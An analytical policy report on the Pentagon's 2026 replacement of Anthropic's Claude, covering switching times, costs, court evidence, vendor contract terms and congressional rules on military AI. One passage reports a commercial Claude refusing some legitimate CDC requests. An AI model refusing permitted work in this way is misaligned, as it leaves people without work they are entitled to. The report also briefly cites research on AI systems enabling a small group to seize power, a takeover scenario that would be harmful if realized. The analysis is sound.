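The forecasts ranged from minutes to a year and a half, mostly because they timed different things. Scientific American's estimate of minutes covered only the swap itself, and the magazine warned that retraining staff would take much longer. A source close to Palantir had told the magazine that it was "simple to swap out the models." Even if that is true, the ease of the swap is a poor measure of dependence because it leaves out the time staff need to adjust.

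Saunders, whose company RunSafe Security works for the government, gave the longest forecast. He told Reuters, in the story Air Force Times carried, that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. The entire removal took at most 220 days, almost five months less than the low end of his range. He may have been right about entirely new systems, but the Pentagon mostly needed new models inside platforms it had already approved, and OpenAI's models already had a security approval through Microsoft. Hegseth had also created a board that could waive requirements. The replacements may have gone into service under temporary or lighter approvals, in which case some certification work may still be unfinished.

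The February deadline came closest to the actual switching time, although nobody seems to have based it on an estimate of the work. A deadline can itself affect how long a switch takes, since officials who have six months will drop some tasks and rush others. The close match therefore doesn't show that the president's staff forecast the switching time well.

Adding ChatGPT to GenAI.mil took 203 days from announcement to launch, close to the 220 days for removing Claude. Two cases are too few to establish a normal time, and these two overlapped and may have competed for the same people. Still, seven months is a reasonable guess for how long the Pentagon would need for its next change of frontier model.

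### The costs

Most public information about the costs comes from the Reuters story, which is based on March interviews with Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors. Some spoke anonymously, and many were unhappy with the order. Their accounts are useful for identifying the kinds of cost but not for estimating the total.

The largest burden they described was rebuilding tools and workflows. Maven was the main example, since engineers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build prompts and workflows for it. Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon expected to lose agents they had made to sift through large amounts of data. They were also losing Claude Code itself, which several people said was widely used. One senior official acknowledged the developers' frustration but said they should not have relied on a single tool.

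An official said that people who had used Claude to query large datasets had in some cases gone back to doing it by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. This is direct evidence of a loss, but it also shows that staff could still do those tasks manually. The official did not say how much slower the work became. Part of this loss was avoidable, because the Pentagon had allowed six months and these offices stopped within weeks. The same official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this."

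Other staff delayed the replacement. A Pentagon technologist said some were "slow-rolling" it because they were still using Claude to create automated workflows. They were becoming more dependent on a model they had been ordered to remove. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. That was a reasonable bet at the time, since on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "we are very close here," according to the California court. Delay can therefore mean that an office cannot work without a tool, or only that it expects the order to be withdrawn.

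Outside the military, at least one agency ordered work to stop altogether. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, told its teams to "pause work" that it funded wherever they were using Anthropic's AI, and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. The Department of Homeland Security told its staff to block all its users from Anthropic's tools. It is hard to know how much either agency lost, because the injunction came within a month.

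Contractors also faced disruption. Trade associations told the California court that companies had seen "workflows thrown into disarray" and had to reengineer what they sold to the government. The associations were arguing against the designation, so they had reason to stress the damage. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration contract, so at least some of this reengineering was feasible.

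### "No operational impact"

Stan reported in October that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, claimed "no operational impact." Sankar had an obvious interest in making that claim, because Palantir sells the ability to change models. In the same interview, he said this ability had driven the company's commercial growth.

His claim does not necessarily conflict with the complaints from March, because an operation can go ahead on time while analysts work longer hours and engineers rebuild software. The timing of the switch also made a visible failure less likely than it might have been in the first week of March. The military kept Claude through the most intense weeks of the war, and by July its commanders were running out of targets.

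Michael also called the change a success, citing Maven users' praise for ChatGPT and Grok. In March an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both could be right, because the models improved over the six months between the two statements. The Pentagon probably stopped installing new versions of Claude once it had decided to leave, though this is not confirmed. If so, users were comparing new models with an old one. It would be fairer to compare the replacements with the version of Claude that users would otherwise have had by September. Rapid progress in AI makes the loss from leaving a vendor look smaller than it is, because the replacement is usually newer than the model it replaces.

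Michael's admissions are more credible than his praise because they expose a failure by the department he helps run, although they also help justify his decision to bring in other vendors. In September he said that being "solely reliant on one model" would have been a mistake even without the dispute, since that model might have fallen behind its rivals. He had said much the same in March. No other official seems to have disputed these statements.

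### What made leaving easier

Anthropic's rivals Google, OpenAI and xAI had held agreements with the Pentagon since the summer of 2025, and OpenAI announced a classified deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Michael said he wanted to give every company the same terms because "I need redundancy." But signing a contract is only the first step in replacing a vendor. By his account, Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" because it had provided forward-deployed engineers, who work alongside a customer's staff, while its competitors had pursued such customers less aggressively. The number of cleared engineers a vendor keeps inside an agency might therefore be a better sign of dependence than the number of companies under contract. Outsiders could roughly estimate the number of engineers from job advertisements.

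Palantir's platform could also run other companies' models. Without it, each command might have had to connect the new models to its own data. Palantir still had to rebuild parts of its system, but this meant that much of the work fell to one company with a strong commercial reason to finish it. This also increased dependence on Palantir, which now knew better than anyone how to replace one model with another.

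During the negotiations, Amodei repeatedly told the Pentagon that Anthropic would help remove Claude if officials decided it was the wrong vendor, and he later offered to keep supplying models at nominal cost. President Trump meanwhile threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. Amodei's first offers of help came before the threat, so the threat does not explain them, but it may have influenced his later offer to keep supplying models. The effect of these offers is hard to judge because it is not public how much help the Pentagon accepted.

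The notice period probably helped the most. The Pentagon could keep its working copy until the replacement was ready, so it had to pay for rebuilding but avoided most of the monthly loss in the exit-cost formula. Even a hostile vendor could not have switched the model off, though it could have withdrawn its engineers and contested the license. By contrast, when a model runs on the vendor's own servers, the vendor can end access in minutes.

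### What the courts put on record

The dispute was about the punishment of Anthropic, so neither court had to decide how much the Pentagon relied on Claude. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the appeals court, states that the case was not about "forcing the Department of War to do business with Anthropic." MeriTalk noted that Judge Rita Lin, who ruled for the company in California, left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor by lawful means. Still, the opinions and sworn declarations contain the best public evidence of reliance, because each side had a chance to contradict the other.

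That evidence is limited because nobody cross-examined the officials and executives who gave declarations. The two sides in the California case had agreed to a decision on the written record, according to Lawfare's Parloff.

The government's own actions are the most persuasive evidence of dependence. Hegseth's announcement said Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic's lawyers pointed out the contradiction in requiring this while banning contractors from using the company. An agency that really feared sabotage and could manage without the model would presumably have switched it off at once, as several civilian agencies did.

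Praise for Claude is weaker evidence of dependence, because users can admire a product and still be able to replace it. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, swore that apart from the dispute over usage limits, government customers had given only positive feedback on the model's performance. The Pentagon did not rebut this. According to an undisputed account, Hegseth told the company in February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities."

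In his first declaration, on March 17, Michael swore that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation, and he warned of grave risks if they did. This is good evidence that he thought operations relied on Claude, although he was wrong about how Claude could fail. In his next declaration, a week later, he omitted the claim and discussed only the risk in future model updates. The government eventually conceded that real-time access was not its true concern.

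A more realistic failure is that a model refuses a request because of how its developer trained it, which can happen without anyone changing the model after delivery. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. The military used a version adapted for national security work, so the same refusals might not have occurred there. But an agency cannot rule out refusals it has not encountered, because testing can find only those the testers think to look for.

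Before excluding a supplier under the first statute, the Pentagon must tell Congress which less intrusive measures it considered and why they would not work. The California court found no such discussion in any of Hegseth's six notices. A serious answer would have had to describe the available alternatives and what using them would involve, which is much of what an outsider wants to know about dependence. Future notices are worth reading because they could contain this information.

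The court observed that the government had shown no harm from more than five months under the injunction, during which the Pentagon was free to keep using Claude or stop. This suggests that continued access to Claude was not dangerous, but it does not indicate what effect losing Claude would have had.

The appeals court in Washington largely assumed that the Pentagon relied on Claude. Its April order said that the Pentagon had used Claude "in connection with various military operations" since 2024, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the majority found "ample support" for the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut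 down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, according to Federal Times. His concern assumes that the operations could not continue without the model. The judges deferred to Hegseth's assessment and did not measure the reliance themselves.

The two courts drew different lessons from the same relationship. Judge Lin saw a contract dispute with a supplier that had a long record of good service. Thayer (2026) objected to her decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a "mission-critical" vendor reserves control over lawful uses. On this view, a vendor should be allowed to insist on less as an agency comes to depend on it more. Dependence usually gives the vendor more bargaining power, so this would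 reverse its effect, and it could make companies wary of becoming critical.

The Clearinghouse says that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation. But the government, which was in a better position to know, argued in the California litigation that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. An observer who watched only for a cancellation could have missed much of the removal.

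### Scoring the signals from January 2026

The table scores each kind of public evidence by whether it would have led an outsider in January 2026 to identify Anthropic as the vendor the Pentagon depended on most. The scoring is this report's own analysis, and it takes Michael's statement about relying on one model as the correct answer.

| Signal | What was public in January | Vendor it pointed to | Score |
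| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User counts | A million GenAI.mil users in a month, all on Gemini | Google | Wrong |
| Use in targeting and intelligence | Claude offered to intelligence and defense agencies through Palantir | Anthropic | Right, but details came later |
| Classified approval | Claude on an approved platform; OpenAI's models approved through Microsoft | Anthropic and OpenAI | Half right |
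| Award ceilings | $200 million for each of four vendors | None | No help |
| Sole-source justifications | Palantir named as Maven's only possible supplier | Palantir | Right about the integrator only |
| Budget documents | Money for Maven, with no model named | None | No help |

User counts were the worst indicator of dependence. By that measure, the Pentagon depended most on Google, whose Gemini had been on the platform for only a few weeks, on an unclassified network, where staff used it mostly for paperwork. The Pentagon has not had to remove Gemini, so the effect of losing it is untested, but it is hard to believe that removing a month-old writing assistant would have needed a six-month phase-out.

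The classified signals best identified the vendor that agencies depended on. Anyone who believed the press reports that Claude was the only approved model would have picked the right vendor, even though OpenAI's models were also approved. Claude was different because engineers had installed it in Maven and built workflows around it, but most of the detailed reporting on that appeared only after the dispute began. In January, an outsider would have had to infer it from Palantir's partnership with Anthropic and Palantir's role in Maven.

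The two successful signals are also closely related. Claude's approval and its use in Maven both trace back to the arrangement with Palantir in 2024, so they should count as little more than one success. And one success is modest evidence when there were only four vendors to choose from, because a signal that pointed at random would have been right a quarter of the time. An observer who began by thinking it equally likely that classified use was a perfect guide or a random one should now put the chance of a perfect guide at 80%:

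0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8

Even that is generous, because the signals in the table were chosen with the answer already known.

An outsider could have identified the vendor in January, but none of the signals would have predicted whether removing it would take weeks or years. The closest thing to an estimate concerned a different supplier, Palantir. The Army said in 2023 that replacing Palantir's whole system would cause several years of delays.

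### What one case cannot prove

The Pentagon spent seven months replacing Claude in an orderly way, which offers little guidance about the effects of a sudden loss. Nobody knows what would have happened to Maven if its language model had stopped working on the second day of the war.

It did not test dependence on frontier vendors as a group either. Sankar said the Pentagon was also using Nvidia's Nemotron, an open-weight model, so users can run their own copy. If Nemotron were doing much of Claude's old work, dependence on these vendors would be lower than it looks, but no public figures show how much of that work it does.

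Other agencies may not move at the same speed. The president had given a public order, officials feared for their careers, and the Pentagon could waive many of its own rules. A smaller intelligence service without an integrator like Palantir might need much longer, while an agency that started with several tested models might need only days.

The case also doesn't show whether anyone other than the Pentagon's leaders could have imposed terms. Hegseth was willing to accept whatever disruption leaving caused to avoid a vendor's limits. This suggests that he expected the disruption to matter less to him than getting his way, although he may have underestimated it. A legislature that wanted an audit less than he wanted unrestricted use might have given up when faced with the same disruption.

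### Google in 2018 and Microsoft in 2025

Two earlier withdrawals are slightly informative because the vendor made the decision in both. In June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google told staff it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, under which it was helping build software to identify objects in drone video. Google kept working on the project until the contract ended in March 2019. Other companies continued the project, and Palantir later became its main supplier.

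Google's departure did not stop Maven, but the project was less than two years old and military commands had not yet built their routines around it. The Pentagon also had about nine months' notice, more than it later gave itself to stop using Claude. The case fits the theory that a vendor's departure causes little disruption early on, but the support is weak because no public study seems to have measured how much time the project lost.

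The other case involves Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit. In August 2025 *The Guardian* and two partner outlets reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and, about seven weeks later, disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services the unit used. According to *The Guardian*, the unit had moved the data within days of the first article.

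Unit 8200 could leave Microsoft quickly because recordings are much easier to move than workflows. A customer can copy files to another company's servers and open them there, but a prompt tuned to one model may work badly on another. The speed of the exit is therefore weak evidence of how long an agency would need to replace a language model. The exit also shows that warning a customer of a cutoff can weaken the vendor's position, because the customer may leave before the cutoff takes effect. Less is known about the AI services that Microsoft disabled, including whether the unit had a replacement ready.

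## The terms agencies and vendors have agreed

The conditions that someone has obtained on an agency's use of AI are more direct evidence of whether anyone can still set them than user counts, contracts or budgets are. Comparing these conditions by date shows how the ability to negotiate them changed. In 2026, vendors became less able to set conditions on the Pentagon's classified work. Until February, the model that work relied on most came with two prohibitions written by its vendor. By June, the president had ordered agencies to ensure that no vendor could block the use of a model they depend on.

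| Date | Who set the term | Main content | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | OpenAI | No military use | Dropped by summer 2025 |
| Until February 2026 | Anthropic | No mass domestic surveillance, no fully autonomous weapons | Ended with Claude's removal |
| December 2025 | Congress | Assessments, security standards and reports on military AI | In force |
| January 9, 2026 | Hegseth | "Any lawful use" in every AI contract | Ordered; clause apparently unpublished |
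| February 27 | OpenAI and the Pentagon | "All lawful purposes," with limits tied to existing rules | Passages published |
| March 2 | OpenAI and the Pentagon | No intentional domestic surveillance | Announced; unsigned the next day |
| May 1 | Eight companies and the Pentagon | Unknown | Unpublished |
| June 5 | President Trump | No vendor able to disable a system | In force |
| June | GSA | Civilian agencies limited to each contract's purposes | Proposed |
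| June and July | House and Senate committees | Rules on human judgment, records and nuclear launch | Apparently pending |
| September 29 | Companies and President Trump | Safety teams and outside audits | Voluntary |

### Anthropic's two limits

The day before Hegseth's deadline, Amodei (2026) explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* why Anthropic would not give up its last two limits. His concern about surveillance was mostly with legal practices. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a model could combine millions of them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and a rule that bans only illegal surveillance would not prevent this.

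His case against fully autonomous weapons was more provisional. He accepted that they might one day be critical to national defense, but considered today's models too unreliable to run them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

Amodei also wrote that the two uses had "never been included" in Anthropic's Pentagon contracts and that, as far as the company knew, the limits had not slowed adoption. He had an interest in saying so, but the Pentagon came to rely on Claude while the limits applied, so they cannot have been a serious obstacle in 2024.

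Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic enforced the limits through both its contracts and safeguards in the model. The California court later found that the limits were purely contractual. The court's finding is better evidence for the military version because both sides could dispute it.

### "Any lawful use"

Hegseth's January strategy gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts (Defense One, 2026). According to LexBlog, a site for lawyers' commentary, the principle behind the order is that usage policies should add no constraints beyond those in statute. Under that principle, only Congress could add a limit the Pentagon did not want.

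Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal," or for weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Common Dreams. Taken literally, his statement means the two sides agreed on what the military should not do. They disagreed on who would decide whether a particular use was prohibited, and probably on which uses were. If buying and analyzing Americans' location records is legal, it falls outside the surveillance Parnell called illegal, and "any lawful use" would allow it.

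Companies other than Anthropic were also affected. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* says the tension between the Pentagon and AI developers over the scope of use began in the last quarter of 2025.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of the classified deal the company reached on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes," and the published text ties each limit to rules that OpenAI does not write.

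The weapons clause bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own, but only where a law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy "requires human control." The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who notes that this standard does not require manual control. A person can assess the surroundings and deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. The deputy secretary can also waive the directive's review process in cases of urgent military need. On Sayler's reading, policy may rarely require human control, so the clause may prohibit very little.

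OpenAI says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by changing its own rules. The published passages only partly support this. The sentence about testing cites the directive with its date, January 25, 2023, but the sentence about human control mentions only "Department policy", without a date. This could soon matter, because in June the president ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

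The original surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information." A program with a few internal rules might not count as unconstrained, and data that anyone can buy might not count as private. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman went back to the Pentagon after a public backlash. TechRadar reports that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown conceded that the first version had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about legal surveillance that AI might make possible.

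The wording OpenAI published on March 2 bars intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, and says the Pentagon understands this to cover deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired" personal data. That addresses Amodei's main example, at least on paper. But the clause opens with "Consistent with applicable laws," so it could be read as banning only what the law already bans. The mention of purchased data counts against that reading, since it would add little if the clause covered only illegal surveillance. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" also leave out Americans' messages that analysts pick up while looking for something else.

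OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. That promise is not in the contract language OpenAI published. It seems to cover NGA, the satellite imagery agency, which was still running part of Maven when the deal was signed. Michael said in September that Maven's users had ChatGPT. Either NGA's analysts don't have it, a newer agreement exists, or Maven gets OpenAI's models under other terms, such as Microsoft's.

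OpenAI accepted narrower prohibitions than Anthropic did, but it may be better able to enforce them. It says that its models run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that it controls and can update, and that its cleared engineers work with the government. Anthropic handed over a finished model and could not see how the military used it. OpenAI also claims that its deal has more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, but outsiders cannot verify this without both contracts.

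The company's argument that a cloud-only model cannot power fully autonomous weapons is weaker. It depends on the weapon having to carry the model on board, but a drone with a reliable data link could take instructions from a remote model.

### The contracts nobody has published

| Agreement | What the public can read |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Pentagon contracts | Descriptions by the company, officials and the courts |
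| OpenAI's classified agreement | Passages OpenAI chose, with no confirmation that the March wording was signed |
| xAI's and Google's classified agreements | That they exist |
| The agreements of May 2026 | The companies' names and the classification levels |
| Palantir's agreements with model makers | Almost nothing |
| The Pentagon's standard "any lawful use" clause | The order to write it |

OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and Michael has said he also wanted uniform terms. It is not known whether Google or xAI has the March surveillance wording. The day before the deadline, more than 100 Google workers asked their chief scientist for limits like Anthropic's, Fortune reported, so Google had some internal pressure to seek them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) celebrates the May agreements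 but does not give their terms.

Publishing only some of a contract's terms is a problem even when everything published is accurate, because a published clause can ban a use while an unpublished one allows exceptions. The Intercept (2026) criticized OpenAI's "muddled messaging" in the week after the deal, when the company's account of the terms kept changing. For the later agreements, there is no public account of the terms to examine.

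### The June memorandum

On June 5 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), a directive on AI for the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and tells agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several companies. It also requires them to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

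This rule could conflict with OpenAI's agreement. A safety filter that refuses a request prevents that use, and OpenAI says it has full discretion over its filters. The two may be compatible if the government approved the filters in advance, or if the rule covers only the shutdown of a whole system. Nobody has said publicly whether the Pentagon changed OpenAI's contract to comply.

The memorandum directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to terminate contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year if it needs the company for national security, and must report the exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. An exception would be close to an official admission that the agency depends on a specific vendor. The memorandum does not require anyone to publish these exceptions, but Congress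 could ask for a count.

The memorandum also prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance," a restriction missing from the administration's earlier AI directives, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The restriction adds little to existing law, which already banned unlawful surveillance. Small Wars Journal (2026) called the civil liberties language strong but noted that it has no dedicated oversight mechanism, unlike the rules on buying AI. The memorandum replaced an earlier one, and the next president could remove all of these terms just as easily.

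### A clause for civilian agencies

In March 2026 GSA proposed a standard AI clause for the contracts it manages, mostly for civilian agencies. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the draft gave the government an "irrevocable" license to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overrode conflicting commercial terms. The clause would have extended the Pentagon's demand to much of the rest of government.

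GSA backed down after companies objected. The June version limits the license to the purposes in each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also gives separate duties to a model's developer, the host, the integrator and the company that delivers the finished product. These separate duties would help with a problem in the Maven arrangement, where a term that binds one company may not bind the next. But the clause exempts models built into common commercial products and models whose role is "incidental" to the purchase, without defining "incidental". Comments closed in early August, and GSA does not appear to have issued a final clause.

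### What Congress has required so far

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year, and the act for fiscal 2026 contains nearly two dozen AI provisions. Basumallik and colleagues closely examine five, which mostly require the Pentagon to study, assess and report. None of them bans a use of frontier models or requires an agency to keep a tested substitute.

Section 1533, the most relevant provision, requires a standard way of assessing the Pentagon's AI models by June 2027 and assessments of its major AI systems by January 2028. Claude reached classified networks in November 2024, so a system built around it then could have run for more than three years before this law required an assessment. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that this could miss powerful systems with few users.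 For example, a model used only by an intelligence team of 300 would not count, even if the team could not work without it.

Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to send Congress an unclassified notice, with reasons, within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09. Section 1513 calls for security standards for AI contractors. Section 1535 sets up a committee on advanced AI that must report by January 31, 2027, though as of June 30 no public document showed that it existed or had met.

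The drafts for fiscal 2027 go further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate committee's version would require human supervision of autonomous weapons and military AI, ways to intervene or shut a system down, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival Democratic bills.

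The House version requires the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons policy within a year and to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and stopping the use of force. The drafts also include provisions to promote competition in AI purchasing, which could reduce vendor lock-in.

None of this appears to be law yet. The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. In the Senate, a motion to begin debate had failed on July 14 by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 in favor it needed (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) was still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers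 to put stronger AI limits in the final act.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, was signed on September 29. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. The reported commitments concern how the companies manage their own risks, and none limits what a security agency may do with a model.

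### Do terms have to come before integration?

One argument for settling terms early is that an agency can leave a vendor most easily before it has built anything around the vendor's model. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes a more far-reaching case. A coup has usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. If AI systems do their work, a small group could seize power with far less human help. Davidson and colleagues therefore want rules and safeguards against such uses in place before AI systems are capable of helping with a coup. Early on, leaders also do not know who would benefit from having no rules, so more of them have reason to agree to some.

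The record supports the claim that terms are easy to secure early. The Pentagon adopted Claude with Anthropic's two limits, and changing those terms later meant replacing the vendor. OpenAI got its surveillance wording within three days of its deal, well before Maven ran on its models.

There is less evidence that early terms last. Anthropic's limits were in place before integration, but they ended once the Pentagon's leaders decided to accept the consequences of removing them. People also write early terms when they know least about the harms, as Collingridge warned.

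Maven is about as integrated as a military AI system gets, so if Congress enacted the Senate's record-keeping rule and the Pentagon applied it to Maven without much disruption, that would be good evidence against the need to act early. If the Pentagon instead won an exemption for existing systems, the case for acting early would be stronger.

### Who gains from having several vendors

An agency with several working models can drop any vendor that insists on a condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each vendor has a 70% chance of refusing a particular demand, independently of the others. An agency with one vendor faces a 70% chance of refusal, but with four vendors, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Adding vendors therefore helps the agency keep its ability to negotiate terms, while any vendor that acts alone loses that ability.

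The events of 2026 mostly fit. Anthropic refused, and OpenAI and xAI took over the work. The June memorandum then turned this into policy by directing agencies to buy from several companies and to drop those that repeatedly break its rules.

The calculation assumes that vendors decide independently, and they may not. OpenAI says several other frontier labs generally share its red lines, and employees at one lab can push for terms they have seen at another. If all four vendors followed a common standard, the agency would face a 70% chance of refusal however many contracts it had signed. GSA's retreat shows companies can win better terms when many of them object at once. The comparison is only partial because GSA was consulting on a draft and could change its mind without disrupting any agency's work.

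OpenAI's March amendment is a possible counterexample because OpenAI got a new term while rivals were available, but the Pentagon had just lost its main classified model and had little time to find another replacement. A better counterexample would be a vendor that refused a demand today, when ChatGPT and Grok both work in Maven, and kept its place.

### Whether being needed gives a vendor leverage

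Emerson's theory predicts that a vendor can ask for more as an agency comes to depend on it. On this view, a company that cares about limits should make itself hard to replace before insisting on them.

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best available test of a vendor's leverage, and Anthropic lost. The Pentagon needed Anthropic about as much as any agency has needed a frontier vendor, and was using its model during a war. Anthropic still could not keep two limits that the Pentagon had accepted for more than a year, partly because the government could threaten its other business. Anthropic also weakened its own leverage by promising a smooth transition in the same statement in which it refused the Pentagon's terms, which made it hard to threaten disruption.

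Dependence gave Anthropic some leverage. The Pentagon negotiated for months instead of walking away, and even after the formal designation, Michael wrote that the two sides were "very close". Dependence may also explain OpenAI's amendment, which the company requested when the Pentagon most needed a replacement. But public criticism was also strong that week, and Axios reported that the deal looked shaky unless OpenAI addressed the surveillance problem. This case alone can't show whether dependence or public criticism led to the amendment.

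The record therefore counts against the simple version of this view, that a vendor gets its way when an agency needs it. It is consistent with a weaker version, that being needed helps a vendor win modest terms that do not challenge the agency's authority. The exceptions in the June memorandum could provide a future test. If an agency used an exception to keep a vendor that had defied the policy, and the vendor kept its limits, dependence would have protected the vendor. If agencies dropped such vendors even from critical systems, the weaker version would also be in doubt.

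### Can Congress act at any time?

A law could bind every vendor and agency at once, so no company would lose business to a rival by accepting its limits. Amodei argued that Congress should set them in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). The Pentagon's position is that it will accept only limits imposed by statute, which would also require Congress to act. Congress could do so in the annual defense authorization act, which it has enacted for 65 fiscal years in a row, according to the news service Legis1. It used the 2019 act to exclude suppliers, effectively banning the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

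Congress's handling of Directive 3000.09 shows how terms can tighten. In the 2024 act, Congress required a briefing whenever the Pentagon changed the directive. The next year it added annual reports on autonomous weapons, and the year after that, notices of waivers. The Senate's 2027 draft would write much of the policy into law. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement between lawmakers and the Pentagon, which gives Congress reason to tighten the terms further.

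So far, though, Congress has mostly enacted reporting duties, and the binding limits are still in drafts. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the 2027 bill because the administration was fighting Iran without congressional authorization, an objection that had little to do with AI. The bill might have regulated Maven, which commanders relied on in that war. A president who opposed the limits could veto them, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto.

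Both sides agree that Congress keeps the legal power to act, but they disagree over whether it would use that power if doing so disrupted a system that troops rely on. The final text of the 2027 act should provide some evidence. If the target records and shutdown requirements survive and apply to systems already in use, the view that Congress would act will look much stronger. If lawmakers remove them because commanders say they cannot work without the current systems, it will be too late to impose those terms, at least for now. If lawmakers drop them as part of an unrelated bargain, outsiders will learn very little.
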